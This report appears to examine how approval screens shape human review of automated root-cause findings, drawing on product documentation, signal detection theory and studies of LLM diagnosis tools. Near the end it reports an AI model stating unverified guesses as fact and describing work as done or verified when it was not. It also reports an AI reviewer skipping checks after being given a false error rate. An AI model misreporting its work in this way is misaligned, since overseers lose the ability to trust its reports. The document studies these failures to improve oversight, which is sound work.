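# Interface design for human sign-off on automated analysis

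## What a sign-off screen asks the reviewer to do

Many organisations now use software to investigate problems and write up the results. A monitoring tool can search a failing website's logs and write a paragraph identifying the cause. A security tool can label an office computer as compromised. A person often has to approve a result like this before it is accepted or acted on. The recorded approval is a sign-off, the person who gives it is the reviewer, and the screen or message that requests it is the approval prompt.

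The wording and structure of the prompt may affect how well the reviewer judges. A designer can ask the reviewer to endorse a conclusion as correct, which in automated analysis often means agreeing that one thing caused another. Or the designer can ask a narrower question, such as whether the case needs a specialist. No published study appears to compare these two requests in a randomised experiment, so the evidence is indirect and comes from psychology experiments, studies of doctors reading scans, and the behaviour of people using deployed products.

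### One incident, two prompts

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts to fail. An automated analysis concludes that a software release at 14:02 caused the failures. The conclusion is unverified because nobody has run a check that could have shown it to be false. The engineer on call receives one of two prompts.

- Prompt A: "Root cause: the 14:02 release. Approve / Reject"
- Prompt B: "Does this need the database team? Yes / No / Cannot tell from what is shown"

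The first alert in fact fired at 13:58, four minutes before the release. Its timestamp is one click away from either prompt.

An approval prompt has six parts: the claim, the evidence shown, the question, the answers offered, the default and the record. The claim here, that the release caused the failures, appears in Prompt A but not in Prompt B. The evidence shown is whatever the reviewer can see without leaving the prompt, and neither version shows any. Prompt A barely has a question. The word "Approve" beside a claim could mean vouching for it, accepting it as a working theory or letting a rollback go ahead, and the engineer has to guess which. The answers offered limit what the engineer can report. Only Prompt B has an accurate answer for someone who finds the release a plausible cause but has not checked, because "Reject" in Prompt A could mean "wrong" or merely "unproven".

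A sign-off request's default is what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial from a company that sells search and monitoring software, warns designers never to treat silence as approval. In its example, an unanswered request expires after 30 minutes and nothing runs.

A sign-off leaves a record for others to read, but the record doesn't prove that a review took place. Kubernaut is a tool that diagnoses and repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its guide for operators, *Human Approval*, includes a shortcut command that approves the first request in the queue without the operator having to name it. The command also fills in the reason as "Approved after review", so an engineer who runs it without reading anything still leaves a record of a review.

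### Endorsing a cause, routing a case, approving an action

Prompts often merge three requests that call for different kinds of judgement. They ask the reviewer to endorse a causal conclusion, triage the case, and approve an action, such as rolling back the release. Triaging means deciding what should happen to the case next (whether it is urgent, which team should have it, whether anyone needs to investigate) without settling the cause.

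The answers to these questions can differ. Rolling back is usually quick and reversible, so an engineer might sensibly approve it even while thinking that the release probably didn't cause the failures. An engineer might also be certain that the release caused them and still refuse the rollback because the release also closed a security hole. And the database team may be the right people to call even if the release did cause the failures, for instance because it introduced a slow query. If one button covers all of these questions, nobody can later tell from the record which judgement the reviewer made.

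The requests also differ in how much work an honest answer takes. Before approving under Prompt A, taken as an endorsement, the engineer would need to find out:

- when the failures began, and whether 14:02 is the time the release started or finished rolling out;
- whether the release changed anything that a checkout request passes through;
- whether servers still running the old version failed as well;
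- whether undoing the release stops the failures;
- what else changed at about that time, including traffic, the database and the outside payment provider.

Looking up the start time is the most useful check in this case. A release at 14:02 cannot have caused an alert at 13:58, so the engineer can reject the conclusion. The exceptions are if the rollout began before its logged time, the two clocks disagree, or the earlier alert came from a different fault. The other checks are slower, and some need access or knowledge that the person on call may not have.

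Prompt B requires the engineer to know less. They need to know whether the symptoms point to the database (slow queries, refused connections, a full disk), whether the database team is already involved, and how the harm of calling that team needlessly compares with the harm of calling it late. They don't need to know the cause. The 13:58 alert still matters, though, because ruling out the release makes the database a more likely cause. An engineer who has read the automated analysis elsewhere and believed it could answer "No" because of its mistaken conclusion. Answering Prompt B also doesn't correct the analysis, so if the conclusion is already in the incident file, it stays there.

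The two prompts also differ in the visible claim, the decision and the number of answers, so a team that switched from A to B and then saw fewer mistakes could not tell which change had helped.

### What current products put to the reviewer

Elastic's tutorial also concerns a failing checkout. An automated workflow collects the last 30 minutes of error logs, passes them to an AI agent for a root-cause analysis, writes the analysis into the incident's case file and pauses. The engineer then sees a form with a space for notes and one required field, for choosing whether to clear the pricing cache on a single server. The message above the form gives the number of matching log entries, the target, the expected effect and how much of the system the action could affect. It also includes an instruction to read the analysis in the case file before deciding.

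Taken literally, this asks the engineer only to approve an action. The tutorial cautions that the log count is evidence for the reviewer, not a root-cause claim. But the causal conclusion stays in the file whichever answer the engineer gives, and after an approval the workflow adds a comment with the heading "Human decision: approved". A colleague who opens the file later could easily think the engineer had approved the diagnosis too.

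In *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, part of Elastic's product manual, the sample message gives an AI classification of a possibly compromised computer, the rationale, and then the question "Isolate this host?" Answering yes isolates the machine. The workflow records whether the analyst agreed with the classification only if they choose to write a note. For simple decisions, Elastic's *waitForApproval* step supplies two buttons, labeled "Approve" and "Decline" by default, and fails if nobody responds within 24 hours. A team that wants a third answer, such as "cannot tell", has to build a custom form.

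Kubernaut goes further and makes the diagnosis an explicit part of what the operator judges. The checklist in its guide includes "Does the root cause analysis make sense?" and also covers whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the proposed repair suits the problem. The operator then enters a single decision, Approved or Rejected, for all of it. One sample approval carries the message "RCA looks correct" (root-cause analysis), so the decision is evidently meant to include a judgment about the cause. But approval also starts the repair. An operator who doubts the diagnosis but thinks the repair is harmless and worth trying can only explain that in free text.

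The guide's sample request provides a fair amount of evidence: a summary of the cause, a confidence score of 0.85, three supporting observations and one alternative that the system considered. However, that alternative is another way to carry out the repair. The request offers no other explanation of the fault, which is what someone judging a causal conclusion would most want. This wording comes from an earlier version of Kubernaut. Version 1.4 also lets operators substitute a different repair or change its settings as they approve, but a single decision still covers both the cause and the repair.

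Microsoft documents a similar merger in its Azure SRE Agent, which manages applications on the company's cloud. The sample prompt opens with the finding that an application is slow "due to high memory usage", proposes a restart and offers Approve and Deny buttons. Another example puts evidence beside the buttons: memory has climbed since 1:30 AM, there were no recent deployments, and a restart resolved a similar incident in January. After approval, the agent restarts the application and memory use falls from 94% to 42%. The restart worked, but that is little evidence of why memory was climbing, because a restart would free the memory under most explanations.

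Datadog, another monitoring company, comes closest to asking only for endorsement. Its *Knowledge Sources* asks users of its automated investigator to state, at the end of an investigation, whether the conclusion was correct. If it was not, they can supply the right cause with links to the evidence. No repair depends on the answer, but all positive feedback becomes a "memory" that the tool can use in later investigations, so one careless yes may bias future diagnoses.

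Datadog also sells *Case approvals*, a general sign-off feature for incident files. A team member picks one or more reviewers, and the file shows each reviewer's status as Requested, Approved or Declined. Describing the request is optional, so a reviewer can be asked for approval without a stated question and have to infer from the file what approval would mean.

Customers of GitHub, the code-hosting service, can have an AI agent triage issues, the bug reports and requests that people file against a software project. According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the agent can set labels, types and other fields, assign an issue to someone or close it, and it attaches a reason and a confidence rating to each change. The default setting applies high-confidence changes immediately and holds the rest for a person to review. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence,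 and approvals for issues* describes a panel where that person selects Accept or Decline for each suggestion, or Accept all. GitHub (2026) released the feature as a public preview in July and called approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", since an agent with the right permissions can make the changes directly.

GitHub's prompt is close to Prompt B in subject matter but closer to Prompt A in form, because the agent has already picked the assignee and the reviewer says yes or no. Under Prompt B, the reviewer decides whether to send the case to a specialist, close it or return it for more work. None of the sample prompts from these companies presents this routing decision as an open question with a "cannot tell" answer.

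### Why organisations require sign-off

Reviewers need reasons for a sign-off partly because they are responsible for it. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that professionals such as doctors have a duty to gather and weigh the relevant information and to know the reasons for what they do. Someone who can give reasons can answer for a past decision and guide the next one. A named approver who can't give reasons is responsible only in a minimal sense.

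Organisations also expect reviewers to catch errors, above all before an irreversible action. Elastic explains that a weak recommendation wastes an engineer's time while a weak repair changes the live system, so its tutorial places the pause for review immediately before the first step that increases the impact.

The law will also require human oversight in some settings. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone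 acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The release example probably falls outside the high-risk category anyway. According to the amending regulation, a system meant solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency does not serve a safety function, and a tool that diagnoses a shop's checkout seems to be such a system.

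The main hazard in human sign-off is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without enough checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions this bias explicitly and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, but does not prescribe a question or a set of buttons for the screen. Whether awareness helps overseers find errors is an empirical question.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

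Two rates are needed to measure how well a reviewer tells wrong results from correct ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong results that the reviewer rejects or flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct results that the reviewer rejects or flags. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 causal conclusions, of which 20 are wrong, and rejects 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%. A colleague who approves all 100 without looking is right 80 times but has a catch rate of zero. One who rejects all 100 catches every error but has a false alarm rate of 100%. Two further measures, sensitivity (d′) and the response criterion (c), are calculated from both rates. Sensitivity measures the reviewer's skill at telling wrong results from correct ones, and the response criterion measures the reviewer's general readiness to reject.

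A count of approvals does not measure either rate. Kubernaut lists repeated approvals without a rejection among the signs that a type of repair is ready to run unattended, alongside scores for whether the repairs worked. But an inattentive reviewer would produce the same unbroken run of approvals as an accurate tool. To distinguish the two, someone has to know which results were wrong, either by investigating the results afterwards or by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

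Prompt B is harder to score because none of its answers rejects the causal conclusion. An experimenter could count "Yes" and "Cannot tell" as flags, but an engineer may call the database team while still believing that the release was at fault. A fairer test of a triage question would measure whether each case reaches the specialist who can settle it, and how many cases go to specialists who didn't need to see them.

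## Why the question asked can change the answer

A new approval prompt can lead a reviewer to catch more errors either because the reviewer gets better at telling wrong results from correct ones or because they reject more results, both correct and wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Psychologists first used it to study perception and later applied it to juries, factory inspection and medical diagnosis.

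### Caution and discernment

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account, which applies to sign-off as follows. Each result arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong results arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so some correct results look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects a result when suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong results and for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the rejection level. If c is positive, the reviewer needs a lot of suspicion to reject a result and so rejects rarely.

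With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The engineer rejected 12 of 20 wrong conclusions and 8 of 80 correct ones. Suppose the prompt also included the instruction "Reject unless you are sure", and its only effect was to lower the level of suspicion the engineer needs to reject a conclusion. The table compares that change with a real gain in skill.

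| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Sterner prompt, same skill | 78% | 22% | 1.53 | 0 |
| Better skill, same false alarm rate | 78% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.26 |

With the sterner prompt, the engineer catches about four more errors but rejects about ten more correct conclusions, so right answers fall from 84 in 100 to 78. That may still be worthwhile if a missed error is expensive. But the engineer is no better at telling wrong conclusions from correct ones, because the prompt adds no information about the case.

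Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses from 1976 in which different definitions of "reasonable doubt" in the instructions to jurors changed their willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of three software products that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. The share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. The flag rate alone does not show how many of the extra flags were real errors.

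Reviewers may also prefer one button over the other. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for a similar preference by asking whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and then reversing the question, for example by asking whether using it would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models tested this way had a strong preference for the word "No", which explained most of their apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve were reluctant under either wording. An experiment on sign-off could use the same method by asking some reviewers whether a conclusion is right and others whether it is wrong. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion of four models by further training, with no significant change in sensitivity. The two measures can evidently change separately in practice, though this result doesn't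 show that they do so in people.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also applies signal detection theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. Readers comparing papers should check what each one counts as a "hit". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice, while in this report it is rejecting a wrong result. Swapping the two definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

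The formulas also assume that the two sets of suspicion levels follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ will shift with the reviewer's caution. Experimenters can test this assumption with graded answers but not with yes-or-no answers, which is one reason to ask reviewers how sure they are.

The theory predicts that warnings, tone and button labels will mostly move the catch rate and the false alarm rate in the same direction. To raise the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate, a prompt has to change what the reviewer knows or looks at.

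### Several claims behind one button

A causal conclusion is a bundle of claims. To endorse "the 14:02 release caused the outage" is to accept at least that:

- the outage happened as described;
- the release came before it;
- some mechanism connects the two;
- no rival cause explains the outage instead.

Suppose a conclusion requires four claims to be true, and each is 90% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Real claims are rarely independent, since a muddled timeline can make several false at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. For the conclusion to reach 90% if the claims were independent, each would have to be about 97% likely.

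Checking one claim adds less confidence in a conclusion than a reviewer might hope. If an engineer confirms the order of events beyond doubt, the probability that the whole conclusion is correct rises from 66% to 73%. With a single Approve button, the engineer can easily feel that the check covered the whole conclusion.

Asking about each claim separately should catch more errors, especially in the claims that take the most work to check, such as the absence of a rival cause. But it can also raise more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of true claims, independently for each claim, about 34% of fully correct conclusions with four claims will attract at least one objection. A fair test of itemised prompts therefore has to count false alarms as well as errors caught.

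For a routing question, the possible database faults count together, because any one of them is reason enough to call the database team. The chance that the case needs that team can therefore be higher than the chance of any particular diagnosis.

### How sure a reviewer needs to be

How certain a reviewer should be before endorsing a causal conclusion depends on the losses from being wrong. Let P be the probability that the conclusion is correct, W the loss from endorsing a wrong conclusion, and D the loss from withholding a right one. The expected loss is (1 − P) × W for endorsing and P × D for withholding, so endorsing has the lower expected loss when P exceeds W/(W + D).

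Doctors have used this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer proposed it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the endorsement rule with H in place of W and B in place of D. The threshold can be almost any probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

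Referral has drawbacks of its own. Let p be the chance that the case needs a specialist, L the loss from failing to call one who was needed, and k the loss from making the referral. Referral is worthwhile when p × L exceeds k, which means p must exceed k/L. If a referral takes 30 minutes of a specialist's time and a missed one wastes 20 hours, the threshold is 0.5/20, or 2.5%.

The same evidence can therefore justify a referral but not an endorsement. Suppose the engineer considers each of the four claims above 90% likely, and so gives the release a 66% chance of being the cause. A wrong endorsement would waste six hours on the wrong problem, and withholding a right one would add two hours of repeated investigation. The endorsement threshold is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, so the engineer should not endorse. If a database fault accounts for about a third of the remaining 34%, there is an 11% chance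 that the database team is needed. That is more than four times the referral threshold, so the engineer should call them. This holds even if the loss is only five hours, which raises the threshold to 10%.

These figures are invented, and the referral rule assumes that the specialist prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic. If the specialist prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles to 5%. The cost k also has to include any delay to other cases when specialists are busy.

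*Suspected cancer* (2015), official guidance for family doctors from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends referral on weak evidence. NICE based its urgent referral pathway on symptoms that carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. At a 3% risk, 97 of every 100 patients referred do not have cancer, and a doctor who refers one is not claiming that the patient has it. NICE used a lower threshold for children and young people, and did not apply the 3% figure to routine referrals or to tests that family doctors can readily order. Its committee chose the figure by consensus, on pragmatic grounds, rather than calculating it from a formula. Under the k/L rule, though, the figure implies that missing a cancer is about 33 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral.

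It is often best to find out more before either dismissing a possibility or acting on it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two probability thresholds. A doctor rules out tuberculosis below the lower one, treats it above the upper one, and orders a test in between. An Approve/Reject prompt has no option for that middle range. Radiologists faced a similar difficulty when doctors were found to disagree about the same X-rays, partly because some were readier than others to report disease. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low bar for suspicion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high bar.

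If reviewers consider the consequences of a wrong answer even roughly, they should flag more cases when asked whether to refer a case than when asked whether to reject its conclusion, given the same evidence. This difference wouldn't mean that the referral question had made them better at spotting errors. If the prompt doesn't state the consequences, each reviewer has to guess them, so equally skilled reviewers may still disagree.

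### The price of checking

Everything so far takes the reviewer's evidence as given. In practice reviewers decide how much to look at, and looking takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models that choice. (The title refers to an efficiency engineer who shaved with two razors to save 44 seconds, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.)

In the model, an automated draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Fixing an error takes R minutes, and missing it adds C minutes of work later. The checking time that minimises the expected total time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R). If q is below q†, checking isn't worthwhile. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and C at 600, q† is about 0.85%, and the best checking time is about 12 minutes for a tool that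 errs 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that errs 1% of the time.

As long as q stays above q†, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the rate q†, so a more accurate tool saves checking time but does not reduce the errors that escape. Making checking easier does reduce them. In the example, halving κ halves q†. This is a reason to put decisive evidence next to the question, though Lijo does not test that prediction.

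In the model, reviewers lose much more time by trusting drafts too much than by trusting them too little. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effect of missed errors is included, provided the true rate is above about 8.5%. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, some of which contained one seeded error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so a full check cost 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. (This is higher than 0.85% because it compares a complete check with none, at different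 prices.)

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed the arithmetic closely. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them. It hardly ever checked just a few figures, although under the model checking should increase gradually with the error rate, and a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

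Lijo then told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so wrong figures got through only when it hadn't looked up the relevant lines.

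The experiment tested one model with its costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how often people skip checks. It is still relevant to interface design because a confidence score on a prompt works as a stated error rate. At Lijo's prices, a score of 0.85, like the one in Kubernaut's sample request, would justify a full check if taken literally, while a score of 0.97 would justify none. A score that is too high can lower the reviewer's sensitivity even when the available evidence is the same, because the reviewer doesn't open that evidence.

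### Reading the conclusion first

A visible conclusion might sway even a reviewer who does check. One possible reason from psychology is anchoring, in which a number or answer seen early pulls later judgements towards it. Lijo cites two relevant findings, both about AI reviewers. AI judges shown earlier scores stayed close to them even when told to disregard them. In code reviews, removing misleading background information restored the AI's ability to detect faults, but warning about it did not. If people behave similarly, removing the conclusion from the screen should work better than adding "do not rely on this".

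Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments on a related effect, in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true to see how well it fits the evidence, and that they then frame the problem, interpret the evidence and search for information around that assumption, at the expense of viable alternatives.

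A reviewer at a sign-off screen usually reads an explanation that software has written rather than producing one. But Tešić and Hahn summarise consistent research in which giving people an explanation for an event also raised their confidence in it. And deciding whether to approve a diagnosis invites the step Koehler describes, in which the reviewer supposes that the release caused the problem and then checks whether the facts fit.

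Many facts will fit a wrong diagnosis. The engineer would expect failures after 14:02 if the release caused them, but also if a database fault had begun at 13:58. A reviewer who looks only for confirming evidence can find plenty of it without learning which cause is right. It is more useful to look for evidence that would be surprising if the conclusion were true, such as the 13:58 alert.

In signal detection terms, extra confidence in every conclusion, right or wrong, could raise c, which lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. One-sided searching could lower d′. Both effects should shrink if reviewers look at the evidence and record their own view before they see the machine's, or if the prompt asks them to consider a rival cause. A triage question such as "Does this need the database team?" may also help, because reviewers can answer it without first supposing that the release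 is to blame. It would help less if they have already read the analysis.

### What a narrow question may hide

However, people who concentrate on one task often fail to notice unrelated things in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. A reviewer deciding only whether to call the database team might overlook an obvious error in the rest of the analysis.

In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of chest scans. The last scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Questioning afterwards showed that 66% had missed the mass and 30% had missed the nodes. Experience made no detectable difference. In a second study, 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan with a checklist of possible abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the nodes.

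The contrast is striking but does not isolate the effect of the question's breadth. Williams and colleagues did not randomly assign radiologists to the two questions, and the second group viewed two scans online, while the first group viewed seven in person. The list also named a breast mass, so it gave a strong hint as well as a broader task.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers and finds that most do not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors. In one study it describes, radiologists viewed abdominal scans after learning that the patients were either kidney donors or liver donors. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but the number of abnormalities they found there did not differ significantly from the number they found in the other organ. A directed search can help, however. In another study, specialists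 reading brain scans in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 on average.

The objection also applies to endorsement. "Did the release cause this?" directs attention to the release as strongly as the triage question directs it to the database. A designer could widen the triage question by listing several teams along with "none" and "cannot tell", much as the second radiology study listed several abnormalities, but the list would still omit whatever the designer didn't think of. A narrow prompt can be tested by seeding errors both inside and outside its subject. If the objection is right, reviewers will catch far more of the errors inside the subject than outside it, and a catch rate based only on those inside will make the prompt look safer than it is.

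## Automated causal findings: how they go wrong and how reviewers receive them

Reviewers need to know roughly how often a tool is wrong to decide whether to endorse its conclusions and how long to spend checking them. It also helps to know what kinds of errors it makes, because some are harder to catch than others. A reviewer can compare two timestamps in seconds, but may have no way to notice that the tool never examined the system where the fault began. Most of the evidence in this section concerns language models that diagnose software faults, as in the checkout example.

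### How often the named cause is right

In tests published in 2026, the share of correct causes ranged from a few per cent to 100%. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reported the lowest figures, after running six openly available models a total of 48,000 times on faults in two demonstration applications. The task was simpler than a real investigation because each fault had a single cause and software had already reduced the monitoring data to a list of alerts. A model could give three ranked answers, and had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault to be fully correct.

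The best model had a fully correct answer among its three in 36% of runs on the smaller application and 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for three random guesses. The best scores for the top-ranked answer alone were 31% and 3.5%, so a reviewer who approved every top-ranked answer would have been wrong most of the time.

Two later tests used live Kubernetes systems in which the researchers had deliberately caused faults. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that queries logs, measurements and system records, then posts a diagnosis in the engineers' chat channel. The assistant named the right cause for all ten faults. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested a smaller system that runs on a single computer, with four types of fault. The system was right in 85% to 95% of analyses, depending on how widely it searched for evidence.

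*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the cause of a real incident from its title and a short summary. The researchers collected 950 reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause from the summaries. They checked 375 of the models' answers by hand and found 26.4% correct.

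| Test, month in 2026 | Models | Evidence available | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, January | Six open models | Prepared alerts and a map of the system | 36% and 9% (best model, three answers) |
| Senja and colleagues, August | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Live logs, measurements and system records | 10 of 10 |
| Patel and colleagues, September | Qwen2.5-14B | Live logs and system records | 85% to 95% |
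| Tran and colleagues, October | GPT-4.1 and two open models | Title and short summary | 26% |

Differences in task difficulty probably explain much of this spread. Patel and colleagues used a smaller model than four of the six in the January study, but three of the four faults in their test left an obvious sign, such as a connection error, close to the failing component. The models in CloudIR-Bench had no logs, and a skilled engineer could not have worked out many of those causes from a summary either. None of the four tests used the strongest models available by late 2026, which may well do better. An organisation therefore can't use an error rate from these tests in its own approval prompts and has to measure one on its own cases.

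### Symptoms in place of causes

In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to their support cases. The cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across servers. One model in CloudIR-Bench attributed the incident to a failure of the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This explanation repeats the symptom customers had already noticed and lists most of the places where a fault could be.

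According to Tran and colleagues, descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect and B is its cause. Models tend to reproduce A, which is usually in the summary, and to miss or invent B. One such answer, about file upload, still scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the true cause because the two shared so many words. A hurried reviewer could also accept it, since half of the sentence is familiar and correct.

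Of the 99 answers the researchers accepted as correct, only seven matched the true cause precisely, while 90 left out details and two contained factual errors. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 had faulty reasoning. The largest group, 103 answers, fitted none of the researchers' named error types. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, although "cannot tell" would often have been the right response to so little evidence. A reviewer using such a tool will see a cause on almost every prompt, whether or not the evidence supports one.

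A diagnosis can also be true but miss the underlying cause. An engineer who used ARGUS described a failed job where the tool correctly reported that the cluster could not fetch a container image, the packaged software that the job needed. A clean-up rule in Amazon's image store had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to the Amazon account, and its write-up did not indicate this. Someone who approved the diagnosis and restored the image would have got the job running, but the rule could have deleted the next image too.

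Patel and colleagues ran into a similar problem while building their system. An early version did not always collect the field that records why a container stopped. When the operating system killed a container for using too much memory, the model gave a diagnosis of repeated crashes and restarts with a confidence of 0.8. This described the symptom accurately but missed the cause. Adding the missing field fixed the error, and the researchers conclude that the model's confidence reflects how well the available evidence fits together, not whether it is complete.

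ARGUS has a different kind of confidence label, which software calculates from the share of data queries that succeeded and the number of background sources that contributed. Failed queries can lower the label, but a system that ARGUS was never connected to produces none, so the label can read "Very High" even when the decisive evidence is in that system. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers. Three of them either ignored the label under stress or thought it harmful, and one of these three warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Two others found the label useful. The engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct, which the label does not measure.

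### Flaws in the investigation

A wrong conclusion usually follows from mistakes made along the way. Riddell and colleagues sorted these into 16 types, in three groups:

- **General reasoning:** inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong, claiming causal links that nothing supports, relying on weak evidence, fixing on one explanation too early, drawing invalid inferences and contradicting earlier statements.
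- **Diagnosis:** misreading a measurement, blaming the component that shows the symptom, singling out one copy of a service without evidence against that copy, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
- **Procedure:** keeping a belief after contrary evidence, treating imagined tool results as real, speculating at length, repeating steps without progress and making arithmetic errors.

Another model, GPT-5, labelled these failures in 3,073 investigations, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. The average investigation contained about five types of failure. Four types were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one explanation early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to update. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when one of these was present than when it was absent.

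A reviewer who sees only the finished conclusion can't detect any of those four. They would need to know which other explanations the tool considered and what it did with evidence that didn't fit.

A plausible causal path may persuade a reviewer even when the stated cause is wrong. Each answer in the January study had to include a path by which the fault could have spread from its source to the alerts. On the larger application, one model gave a path that existed in the system for 73% of cases but a fully correct cause for fewer than 2%. Both figures count three answers per case. A reviewer who confirms that the release touched a service that checkout depends on has likewise checked only that a path exists. This supports just one of the finding's claims, that a mechanism was possible, and many wrong causes would pass the same check.

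### Guesses stated as fact in everyday work

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models describes mistakes from a sample of 886 of the company's own day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version. The company does not explain how it drew the sample. It used Claude to search the transcripts for clear faults that seemed fixable and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. It then grouped the problems and picked five examples, partly for their severity.

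Of the five groups it illustrates, the largest is stating an unverified guess as fact, with 41 cases in 886 uses (4.6%). In another 16 cases, Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three it invented key details. These figures are not error rates for causal conclusions, because many of the uses probably involved no diagnosis and the count of guesses includes only those that Claude recognised as a problem when it searched the transcripts.

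One of the 41 cases closely resembles the checkout example. An engineer switched on a change to a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude reported that errors had not moved, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 others accumulated under different names. Once the problem was found, Claude estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, when the true figure was about a million. It also listed as part of the incident an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the change went live. The engineer replied that this was a "weird thing to get for this incident" and asked whether Claude was sure.

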